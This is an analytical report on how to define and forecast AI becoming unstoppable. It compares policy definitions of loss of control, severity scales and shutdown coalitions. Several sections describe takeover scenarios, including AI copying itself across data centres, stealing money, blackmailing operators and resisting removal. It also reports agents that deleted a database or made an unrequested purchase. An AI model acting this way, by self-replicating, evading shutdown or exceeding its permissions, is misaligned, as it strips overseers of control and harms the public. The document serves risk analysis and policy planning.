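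Estlund also limits his argument. He defends demanding theories of justice, which he thinks could be true even if no society ever lived up to them, but he says that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. For example, some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. This does not excuse them from attending, but in some practical situations other people have to plan around it. A proposal to release an AI and stop it later if necessary is a practical proposal, so by Estlund's standard it must account for how governments will behave. He is right about the word "unable", but the feasibility reading is still the better guide to whether the company should release the AI.

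### Three ways a response could fail

Writers on AI risk have described disasters in which people fail to respond even though no machine could yet defeat them. The accounts differ on what prevents a response.

Kokotajlo's planning date is the "AI-induced point of no return", after which people concerned about AI risk can do little to reduce it. Because this small group depends on persuading others, the date may arrive while the machines are still easy to unplug. For example, he suggests that AI persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that the group can no longer get a hearing. Ignorance would then block the response, and the group would have lost the influence it needs to correct it. Lawford-Smith's rule about motivation fits this case well, because we assume that the risk reducers will try, and we take everyone else's attitudes as given. On the original reading, nothing has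 yet become unstoppable, since universal agreement would restore everything the group had lost.

Critch described a slower process in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*. Companies adopt AI management software because it makes them more profitable, and the most automated companies negotiate fastest. These companies trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that can run without input from companies outside it. Most of their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

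At first, incentives block a response. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so no board can change the outcome by holding back. Later, people know too little to respond. The companies switch to digital currencies that leave auditors with no useful paper trail, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help, because the goods are cheap and plentiful and harm is hard to prove. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the facilities are everywhere, well defended and intertwined with basic needs. People then depend on them too much, and have lost too much power, to act on what they know. The machines gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

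The production web would become unstoppable on the feasibility reading long before it did on the original one. While people still ran enough of the mines, ports and power stations, they could end it by refusing to work, but each company and country would gain by carrying on. Universal agreement would be enough to stop the web until it could supply and defend itself. Even then, people may be able to shut down a system they rely on, though doing so would cause terrible harm, so it matters how much of the difficulty comes from the web's defences and how much from people's dependence on it.

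The third account is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a gradual loss of control over civilisation, in which incentives could pull the economy, culture and states away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people, for example as workers and taxpayers. Once AI can do the work and generate the revenue, strikes and tax revolts put less pressure on institutions, and a government that neglects its citizens has less to fear. People lose their bargaining power through many separate decisions, each of which may make sense to whoever makes it.

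This can happen without an AI resisting anyone. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. They also describe three routes to disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales set out in 2024: AI systems may exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or take over the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only the first resembles the usual picture of an unstoppable machine.

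Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible". The qualifier "effectively" is needed because people could still reverse the process if every minister, executive and soldier suddenly wanted to, as long as people held the formal powers and the machines needed human upkeep. The scenario could therefore run for years without meeting the 2020 definition of prepotent AI, which Krueger helped to write. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose include measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing excessive AI influence and strengthening human influence. All three are easier while people still have bargaining power.

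### An extinction that people could have prevented

An AI that leads to a preventable human extinction counts as unstoppable on one of the two readings but not on the other. Critch and Krueger set such extinctions aside, describing them as somehow willful, and put the "extinctive" AI that would lead to them in a separate category between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. They say the case may be very important for humanity, and suggest that attentive readers may often need to take "human extinction" in their report to mean involuntary extinction.

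Putting the category there implies that people could not have stopped the AI from transforming the Earth, but could have steered the transformation enough to survive. In a simpler version, they could have stopped the AI itself. Suppose ten countries let AI run their heavy industry, and the combined effect slowly removes oxygen from the air. If one country shuts down its industry alone, it becomes poor and weak, and the oxygen keeps falling. If all ten shut down together, even in the last year, the air recovers. They negotiate every year but never agree, and eventually everybody dies.

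On the original reading, this AI was never prepotent, even though it killed everyone, because it was stoppable throughout. On the feasibility reading, it became unstoppable in the year when no government had a reasonable chance of getting the other nine to cooperate. The AI was also never unsurvivable by Critch and Krueger's standard, because people could always have prevented the extinction, but it was unsurvivable by the standard of what real governments could manage.

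"Willful" is an odd word for these deaths, since they could happen without anyone in the ten countries wanting to die or even behaving unreasonably. Lawford-Smith imagines four furniture removers who drop a piano on a child and can lift it only if all four help. Each has a duty to take his share of the weight, and to try to persuade the others, unless he reasonably believes that somebody else won't help. If they all have good grounds for that belief, none of them has failed in his duty, although the company could have lifted the piano and is to blame for leaving it there. The ten governments may each have equally good grounds for expecting the others to refuse to cooperate. They are also less organised than a removal company, so on her account there may not even be a group to blame.

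Few real disasters would leave the remedy available until the last day. Brennan and Southwood discuss an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, then goes at five to a cinema 65 minutes away. From five o'clock he cannot keep his promise, though he could have kept it at any time before. The ten countries would be in the same position if the loss of oxygen reached a point where it continued without the factories and people could not reverse it. From then on the AI would be unstoppable on both readings. The two readings would still differ about the years before, when an agreement would have worked but no government had much chance of getting one.

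### Does every political failure count?

If failed politics can make an AI unstoppable, it can apparently do the same for any harmful technology. Lawford-Smith begins with the examples of factory farming, nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases, which all still exist despite the harm or danger they cause. If these are all unstoppable, the word describes how badly people govern themselves much more than it describes the technology.

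Under the feasibility reading, something is unstoppable only if a serious attempt to stop it would probably fail. Many harms don't qualify, because they continue only because the people who could end them don't try. For example, a legislature that could ban factory farming within its borders and enforce the ban can stop the farms there, even if it never votes to do so. The impact condition also excludes most harms, since a prepotent AI must change the Earth at least as much as humanity has.

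We can answer the objection more directly by counting a political obstacle only if the AI causes it or keeps it in place. To test whether it does, we imagine the same institutions facing the same physical harm from something that cannot lie, bargain, pay lobbyists or make itself indispensable. If they would cope with that, their failure to stop the AI is due to the AI's own effects. Critch's hypothetical AI that breaks up every group opposing it would then be unstoppable, because it destroys the agreement needed to stop it. An AI would not be unstoppable merely because two rival governments refused to give it up, if they would have refused to give up any profitable machine.

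The restriction is harder to apply to the production web. Competition between companies is much older than AI, but automation makes holding back more damaging to a company. Fossil fuels would also partly qualify by the same test, since their profits have funded their defenders and billions of people have come to depend on them. Supporters of the feasibility reading should probably accept this. Fossil fuels have changed the whole planet and governments have found them very hard to give up, so a definition that puts them near its threshold is not obviously mistaken.

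A harder problem is that judgements about what institutions can manage are often wrong and can affect what happens. Lawford-Smith points out that people could once have asked whether ending slavery was feasible, and we know the answer only because it happened. She also considers a group whose members all agree not to do their parts, which gives each member good evidence that trying would be futile. A forecast could accidentally have the same effect. If forecasters declare in a respected report that an AI is unstoppable because governments will never cooperate, each government gains a reason to expect the others to stand aside, and an excuse for doing so itself. Forecasters could reduce this danger by reporting separately how likely a joint shutdown is to work and how likely governments are to achieve one. In the example of the ten data-centre countries, a joint shutdown would work 95% of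 the time, and the chance of the governments achieving one is currently about 10%.

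## Definitions that make it a matter of degree

The original reading and the feasibility reading both sort AI systems into those that people can stop and those that they can't. A third reading, which we can call the graded reading, treats being unstoppable as a matter of degree, which depends on how hard it would be to regain control and how much people would lose in doing so. For example, three AIs would be unstoppable to different degrees if people could regain control of one by replacing a few servers, of another by shutting down a country's internet for a month, and of the third only by rebuilding most of the world's computers.

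Policymakers usually talk about "loss of control" rather than prepotent AI. Their definitions differ on whether people could regain control and whether the cost of doing so matters.

### What policymakers mean by loss of control

After a summit in 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI companies can meet their safety duties under European Union law. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that scientists from several countries drew up in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 is a 2025 law on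 developers of the most advanced models.

| Text | What counts as loss of control | Can people regain control? | Does it mention cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Possibly, but they see no clear way | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" | In some cases | Yes |
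| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Doesn't specify | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Advanced AI "such as AGI" operates outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Possibly, but they see no clear way | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | The same, without "such as AGI" | Possibly, but they see no clear way | No |
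| California SB 53, 2025 | No definition; developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury | Doesn't specify | No |

The change in the International AI Safety Report's wording affects how it classifies the AI that people could end only by going without electricity worldwide for a month. Under the 2025 wording, people arguably haven't lost control of this AI, because there is a clear, though terrible, way to regain it. Under the 2026 wording they have, because regaining control would be extremely costly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the earlier wording left such cases open. But the newer wording is also further from Critch and Krueger's condition, because it deliberately includes AI that people could stop.

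Under the phrase "no clear path", whether an AI counts as unstoppable depends on what people know. Suppose an AI has a hidden flaw that would let one engineer shut it down in a minute. There is no clear path to stopping it until somebody finds the flaw, and then there is one, though the AI hasn't changed. The 2026 wording fits this case less well, because a one-minute shutdown is neither impossible nor expensive unless we count the cost of finding the flaw.

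The word "reliably" in the EU Code sets a much lower bar. Stix and colleagues describe a coding AI that deleted a database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Neither user could reliably direct the AI, so both cases could count as loss of control if the definition is read literally. Stix and colleagues reject this reading because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. They are probably right about what the drafters intended, but the definition alone doesn't exclude these cases.

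Other definitions of loss of control differ even more. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two United States senators introduced in 2025, would cover an AI that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The Gladstone Action Plan of 2024 refers to an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", which is very close to the unstoppability condition. A minister who hears that an AI company has reported a loss of control therefore can't tell whether somebody needs to restore a backup or humanity has lost its last chance to intervene.

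The definitions also differ on whether people can lose control without any resistance from an AI. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues discuss only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and not the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers both, along with the gradual growth of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence.

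### Apollo Research's three grades

Stix and colleagues tried to make the term more useful by dividing it into degrees. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in detail how an AI could cause a particular outcome. They kept the scenarios that fitted at least one of the four definitions in the EU Code, the Risk Evaluation Act, and the 2025 editions of the safety report and the Singapore Consensus. Of the 40 scenarios left, only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two concern engineered pandemics, two concern attacks on critical infrastructure, and the others cover war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

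Stix and colleagues placed each scenario on two axes. *Severity* is how many people the event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Persistence has two parts, because people may have to prevent the AI from acting further and also halt the harmful process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones up again. In the terms of the 2020 definition, they are asking whether people can stop the transformation, including any part that would continue without the AI, but not whether they can reverse it.

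They used economic cost as a stand-in for both axes. A disaster that harms more people usually costs more, and so does one that lasts longer, as studies of blackouts and recessions suggest. For half of the scenarios they found existing estimates of the cost, and for the other half they made rough calculations of their own. They then converted dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

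A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, or from about 71 to 100 points. The researchers divided the scale into three grades:

- *Deviation:* the AI causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The database deletion belongs here, and none of the 12 scenarios does.
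- *Bounded loss of control:* the AI causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios belong here.
- *Strict loss of control:* the harm is as severe as possible and permanent. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

In one of the bounded scenarios, which illustrates the middle grade, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. They eventually regain control, though at the time they have no clear path to doing so.

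The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues derived it from a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They argue that the boundary suits AI because none of the concrete scenarios falls below it. This is weak support, because the smallest loss in those scenarios is about twenty times as large, so the same evidence would fit a boundary of $20 billion. People who write about loss of control also have little reason to describe small accidents. Stix and colleagues warn that none of the boundaries is exact, and Apollo Research's summary of the study, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes the grades as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

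### Where an unstoppable but survivable AI would go

Stix and colleagues found persistence too difficult to score separately, so they gave each scenario the same score on both axes of the graph. They considered the two axes nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, though they accept that this needn't be true in general.

Severity and persistence can differ a great deal. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become like invasive species in cyberspace, pursuing their own goals. They mention existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. A population of such agents might be nearly impossible to eradicate and yet do little damage. Another AI might destroy $10 trillion of wealth in an hour and then obey the first command to shut down. Only the first resembles an unstoppable AI, but the second would get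 a far higher persistence score because it destroyed so much wealth.

An AI whose effects are permanent but survivable has no clear place in the scheme. Critch's benign but unstoppable builder of infrastructure, for example, isn't a strict loss of control, because the harm is far below the maximum, or a bounded one, because people can't contain it. Stix and colleagues consider only negative outcomes, so they would leave it out. They also exclude human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". An AI that made every important decision forever but kept people comfortable might therefore fully satisfy the unstoppability condition and still have no grade.

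It's unclear whether this last case belongs in the strict grade. The grade's boundary is "existential catastrophe", which the researchers explain as humanity losing control over its future in an absolute sense, and that could include permanent disempowerment. But they describe the grade mainly through extinction, and all four of its scenarios are extinctions. The economic measure wouldn't help classify the case, since a powerless humanity might be richer than ever.

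The strict grade also includes some AI that people could have stopped. The ten countries whose AI-run industry removed oxygen from the air could have saved themselves by acting together, but everybody died, so the strict grade includes this event. Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be overrepresented among the concrete scenarios because its cost is easy to calculate. They suggest that future studies could assess the event just before extinction, such as a pandemic, which people might still have contained.

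We would need to measure persistence separately from damage to grade unstoppability. One option is to measure how much people would have to give up or suffer under the best available plan for regaining control. By that measure, the comfortable but powerless society would score very high, and the AI that destroys $10 trillion and shuts down on request would score close to zero.

### Why a scale suits people responding to an incident

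On the first day of an incident, nobody may know whether control is recoverable. Responders can show that an AI is stoppable by stopping it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the next one will fail. If an emergency plan applied only to unstoppable AI, responders would have to settle this question before using the plan. With a scale, they can act on a rough estimate and revise it as they learn more. Apollo Research recommends different legal duties and responses for each degree, because treating all degrees alike could lead to overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones.

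Regulators already work like this to some extent. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The company will often be unable to establish within two days that a disruption is irreversible, so in practice it has to report its best guess.

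A scale can also record the loss of control before anything goes wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that treats an organisation and its machines as one control system. Such systems often deteriorate unnoticed. Staff grow complacent because there have been no accidents, or their understanding of the machine goes out of date, until a small event exposes several weaknesses at once. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses early. An auditor who could report only "stoppable" or "unstoppable" could not record this decline until it was too late to help.

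These are good reasons for responders and auditors to use a scale, but "unstoppable" can still have a definite meaning, just as "empty" has one on a fuel gauge.

### Turning a scale into a date

A forecast needs an event that either has or hasn't happened by a given date. "AI will become harder to stop during the 2030s" doesn't specify one, since it could be true whether regaining control comes to cost a million dollars or a trillion. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, accordingly lists clear red lines for loss of control among its research priorities. But in the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues warn that thresholds for mandatory action are hard to choose. They add that AI capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands, which would make it hard to tell when a system had crossed even an agreed threshold.

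The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has tried to divide a scale of AI loss of control at observable points. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain the harm. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the report's three authors, says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether the situation can in theory be reversed. People can still change course at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4.

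However, the published criteria for Level 4 are widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more warning signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. None of these concerns reversibility. A popular AI product could meet all four and its maker could still switch it off immediately. The criteria are useful because investigators can check them, but forecasting when AI will reach Level 4 would largely mean predicting how often it will misbehave.

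We can get a date that tracks unstoppability more closely by choosing a limit on the cost of regaining control. Let c(t) be the cost of the cheapest plan that would probably work at time t, and let L be the limit:

T(L) = the first time at which c(t) > L

Raising the limit either moves the date later or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a forecaster expects the cheapest plan for stopping AI to cost $1 billion at the start of 2030 and ten times as much every two years after that. AI then becomes unstoppable in 2030 with a limit of $1.4 billion, in 2036 with a limit of $1 trillion, and in 2040 with a limit of $100 trillion. The forecaster can publish all three dates and let readers choose the limit that suits their purpose. This removes some disagreements that come only from wording, because two people who expect the same costs will give the same date for each limit.

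The calculation can't give a date for AI that is unstoppable in the original sense, because a cost that grows tenfold every two years never becomes infinite. AI becomes unstoppable in that sense only when no plan to stop it would work at any price, for example when machines can run and defend their own power stations. The wording "either extremely costly or impossible" puts impossibility in the same category as a very high cost, and Apollo's formula places extinction only 6.8 points above a loss of $55 trillion. A forecaster who uses a scale of costs therefore still has to estimate separately when stopping AI will become impossible.

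## Who would have to act?

The effort and damage involved in stopping an AI depend partly on who tries. A developer can switch off its own servers with almost no effort or damage, while a foreign government might have to bomb the building that houses them.

We can arrange the main candidates for stopping an AI so that each group includes the one before it. The smallest is the company that developed the AI. The next adds that company's government, the next adds the other states and firms that control advanced chips and data centres, and the last is everyone. Since extra members never reduce what a coalition can do, an AI must move beyond these groups' power in order:

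T(developer) ≤ T(one state) ≤ T(leading states and firms) ≤ T(everyone)

For each group, T is the first date on which it could no longer stop the AI, even if all its members tried. On the original reading, only the last of these dates counts, which is humanity's. The earlier dates matter more for planning, because humanity has no way of deciding to act as a whole, whereas a company can decide in an afternoon.

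### How efforts combine

The size of the group that has to act depends on how its members' efforts add up. The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorts the things that would benefit every country into single best efforts, aggregate efforts and weakest links. If e₁, …, eₙ are the efforts that n countries make, the result depends on:

- *Single best effort:* the largest effort, max(e₁, …, eₙ).
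- *Aggregate effort:* the total, e₁ + … + eₙ.
- *Weakest link:* the smallest effort, min(e₁, …, eₙ).

Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives three examples. One country could save everybody by building a missile system that diverts an asteroid. Slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many countries, but Monaco and Montenegro could stay out without making much difference. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, because the virus can survive in one and spread again.

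Stopping an AI that runs in a single known data centre is a best-effort task, meaning that only one of several parties has to act. The owner can turn it off. If the owner refuses, the state can cut the power, and if the state refuses, another state can destroy the building.

Suppose the AI is spread evenly across data centres in 40 countries. If it needs half of that computing to keep its factories running, the task is an aggregate effort, because any 21 countries can end the transformation by closing their data centres, even if the other 19 refuse to help. But if one surviving copy could take over new machines and rebuild everything, the task is a weakest link, because all 40 countries have to close theirs. So spreading across many countries lets any one of them block the shutdown only if whatever survives there can rebuild the rest.

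Even a best-effort task, which one capable country could do alone, may go undone. Anomaly points out that leaders would rather let another capable country bear the burden. Two states that could each destroy a dangerous data centre might both wait, especially if whoever strikes first will get the blame.

### The developer

While an AI runs only on its developer's servers, the developer is the obvious candidate to stop it. The developer knows where the copies are, has the engineers who understand the system best, and can shut it down without anyone's permission.

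The developer loses this position once someone else has the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. Anybody with the weights and enough chips can run a copy. The developer might publish them, a thief might take them, or the AI might copy itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that places copies of itself in scattered data centres and steals money online to pay for larger projects. Its developer could shut down the original but would have no more authority over the copies than any other company.

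The developer would still have useful knowledge, so larger coalitions would want it as a member. But the developer may be both the group most able to stop the AI early on and perhaps one of the least willing, because it may have more money at stake in the AI than anyone else.

### One state, without anyone's agreement

A government can order a company on its own territory to shut down an AI. It has no such authority abroad, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a powerful state can stop a foreign project without it. A country that races to build AI far beyond human ability may lose control of the system, or may keep control and dominate everybody else. Both outcomes threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals will disable the project before it gets that far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear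 age, and think it already exists.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly aggressive measures a state could take against an AI developer. The state would start by spying on the developer's staff and messages. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which the developer might mistake for ordinary bugs. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and nearby power plants, then physical attacks on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

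The developer's country would struggle to prevent all this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no data centre above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get into an underground data centre.

If they are right, several states could each stop a large AI project alone, without a treaty or a vote. A foreign state may be more willing to do so than the AI's home country, because its hospitals and banks don't run on that AI.

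However, sabotage works best against a project that needs a huge, visible building. Ruining a training run doesn't affect copies already running elsewhere, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that if a single powerful AI gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". Sabotage may also only delay a project. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran continued enriching uranium afterwards.

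The saboteur must also judge correctly whether the project is dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, regardless of what the AI can do. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The argument from sabotage is strong while an AI is still in training at a few large sites, but weak once it has spread.

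### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a rogue AI agent has spread. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and reported the results that October. Fifty people took part, with between 11 and 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, and the fourth had only officials.

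The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each two-hour run had two turns.

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems worldwide, and were taking control of factories. The agents' motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

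During the first turn, the players' plans depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They saw that they couldn't do all of these, because a country can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They also found measures that made sense whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

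After the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also concluded that the United States would need other countries, including China, and many players wanted a private channel to Beijing to be in place before the crisis. They also needed companies, some of them foreign, because the government didn't make or run the robots it wanted to shut down. Players in two runs disagreed about enlisting the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment the response depended on.

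In the exercise, the country the players most needed as a partner against a rogue AI was also the one they might have been preparing to fight a week earlier. A list of candidate coalitions leaves out this difficulty. Uncertainty was enough to cause it, without the AI framing or persuading anyone. A government that guesses wrong on the first day may have alienated an essential member of the coalition by the eighth.

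Role-play is good at exposing conflicts like this because it makes people choose between options that look compatible on paper. It can also show what information they ask for first. These runs can't show whether a shutdown would work, because the scenario fixed in advance how far the AI had spread. Everybody played an American official, so the runs showed that players wanted China's help but not whether China would have given it. Four runs are also too few to estimate how often a real committee would blame the wrong culprit, particularly as RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between them and two-thirds of the players were analysts. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those with the first four could suggest how much the confusion about blame had mattered.

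### The owners of the chips and data centres

The players needed the companies that own the machines, and there may be few such companies for advanced AI. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, few companies can make the chips that run the most capable models, Taiwan is central to producing them, and most AI computing takes place in large data centres. They expect undeclared data centres to be easy to spot in satellite images. A coalition of the main chipmakers, the largest operators and their governments might therefore be small.

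Operators can shut down running copies of the AI at once. Chipmakers can stop supplying new chips, but they can't shut down running copies because the chips they have already sold will keep working.

Suppose a million copies of an AI are running, and a dozen operators own 80% of the chips they run on (the numbers are invented). If those operators close their data centres and keep the AI out, at most 200,000 copies remain. If the AI could then obtain new chips, the remaining copies would multiply, and the small operators who refused to join would have undone everyone else's work. If the chipmakers also stop selling, the remaining copies can run only on the machines that are left. By controlling the supply of chips, a few companies might turn a weakest-link task, in which every operator has to act, into one in which the owners of most of the chips are enough.

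This depends on the AI needing chips that only a few companies make. It also leaves 200,000 copies running, which is acceptable only if they are too few to continue the transformation.

Even a small coalition can be hard to form, and this one would have to include both the United States and China, as well as firms that compete for the same customers. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would have a similar membership. It would aim to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, a much more modest task than shutting an AI down. But they argue that firms might join because members could charge governments higher prices and keep access to valuable markets.

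### Smallpox and the last country

When any surviving copy can grow back, the coalition has to reach everywhere. People did something like this when they eradicated smallpox.

Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, explains why that was a weakest-link task. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A disease dies out in a country if the immune share of the population reaches

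pᶜ = 1 − 1/R₀

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share of people who are immune must be at least 83%. Eradication requires every country to reach that share. If nine countries of equal size immunise 95% of their people and a tenth immunises 60%, the average is above 91%, but the disease survives in the tenth and can return to the others. Smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

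The last country with a disease may have the least reason to eliminate it. As its neighbours eliminate the disease, fewer infections arrive from abroad, so vaccination does less for its own people. Eliminating the disease there would benefit the rest of the world enormously, but in Barrett's model the country considers only its own gain. Ethiopia was one of the last countries with smallpox, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild form of smallpox in circulation.

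*Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), co-written by D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication programme, describes how close the programme came to failing. In 1966 the World Health Assembly debated the plan for three days and passed it with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Between 1967 and 1973 the number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 to five. In India, 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village and eventually every house. Civil war then obstructed the work in Ethiopia, and officials in Somalia refused to report cases until they had become epidemics. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

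If those officials had succeeded in hiding the disease, they could have undone the whole campaign. Countries stop vaccinating once they believe a disease is gone, so the number of people without immunity would have grown each year until it came back.

The smallpox campaign was short of money. According to Barrett, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years, although he estimates in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Every country had to be free of smallpox, but some couldn't eliminate it by themselves, so success depended on other countries helping them and on their letting the vaccinators in. This suggests that a coalition could work around a member without the engineers to find an AI in its networks, as long as that country let in engineers from elsewhere.

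An AI could be harder to eradicate than smallpox. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* attributes the success partly to the virus infecting only humans, never lying dormant in the body, and being easy to recognise. A copy of an AI can sit on a disk for years and look like any other file. On the other hand, smallpox was rarely an emergency for the countries that had to pay for the campaign. An AI that was seizing factories in every country would give each government a strong reason of its own to act, so Barrett's last country might need no persuading.

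### People who would keep the AI running

No country wanted smallpox, but some people would want to keep a dangerous AI. On the original reading they don't matter, because we assume they have changed their minds. In practice they are outside the coalition, and its plan has to work whatever they do.

Some of those who would have to act would also profit from the AI, and past environmental treaties suggest how they might behave. Anomaly compares the treaty that protected the ozone layer with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which did much less. He attributes the difference partly to the fact that the chemicals that destroy ozone had fairly cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. He also suggests that the United States and Australia were reluctant to join Kyoto partly because energy firms that stood to lose their business pressured them. By this reasoning, a company would give up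 a dangerous AI fairly readily if a safer one could do the same work, but would fight hard if giving it up meant closing.

Others might side with the AI because it has persuaded or blackmailed them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it could blackmail people by breaking into cameras and private messages. How many people it would need depends on the task. Suppose one data-centre operator in a thousand secretly decides to keep a copy running. If the AI is in five data centres, each with a different operator, the chance that none of them does this is 99.5%. If it is in 5,000, the chance is below 1%. Even an AI that is barely persuasive could therefore have enough allies if it is in 5,000 data centres, while a very persuasive one in only five might fail to reach the right five people.

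As the effort went on, these holdouts would also make up a growing share of the people who still had copies of the AI. *Towards the endgame and beyond* describes this pattern in vaccination: when nearly everyone else is immune, the people still at risk are increasingly those who refuse the vaccine. Likewise, owners who didn't care about their copies would give them up first, leaving the copies that people were determined to hide.

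A government may also keep an AI running, even if it agrees the AI is dangerous, because it fears that stopping first would leave it at the mercy of a rival country that didn't stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in this position could accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which was three in a million, more than 30,000 times smaller than 10%.

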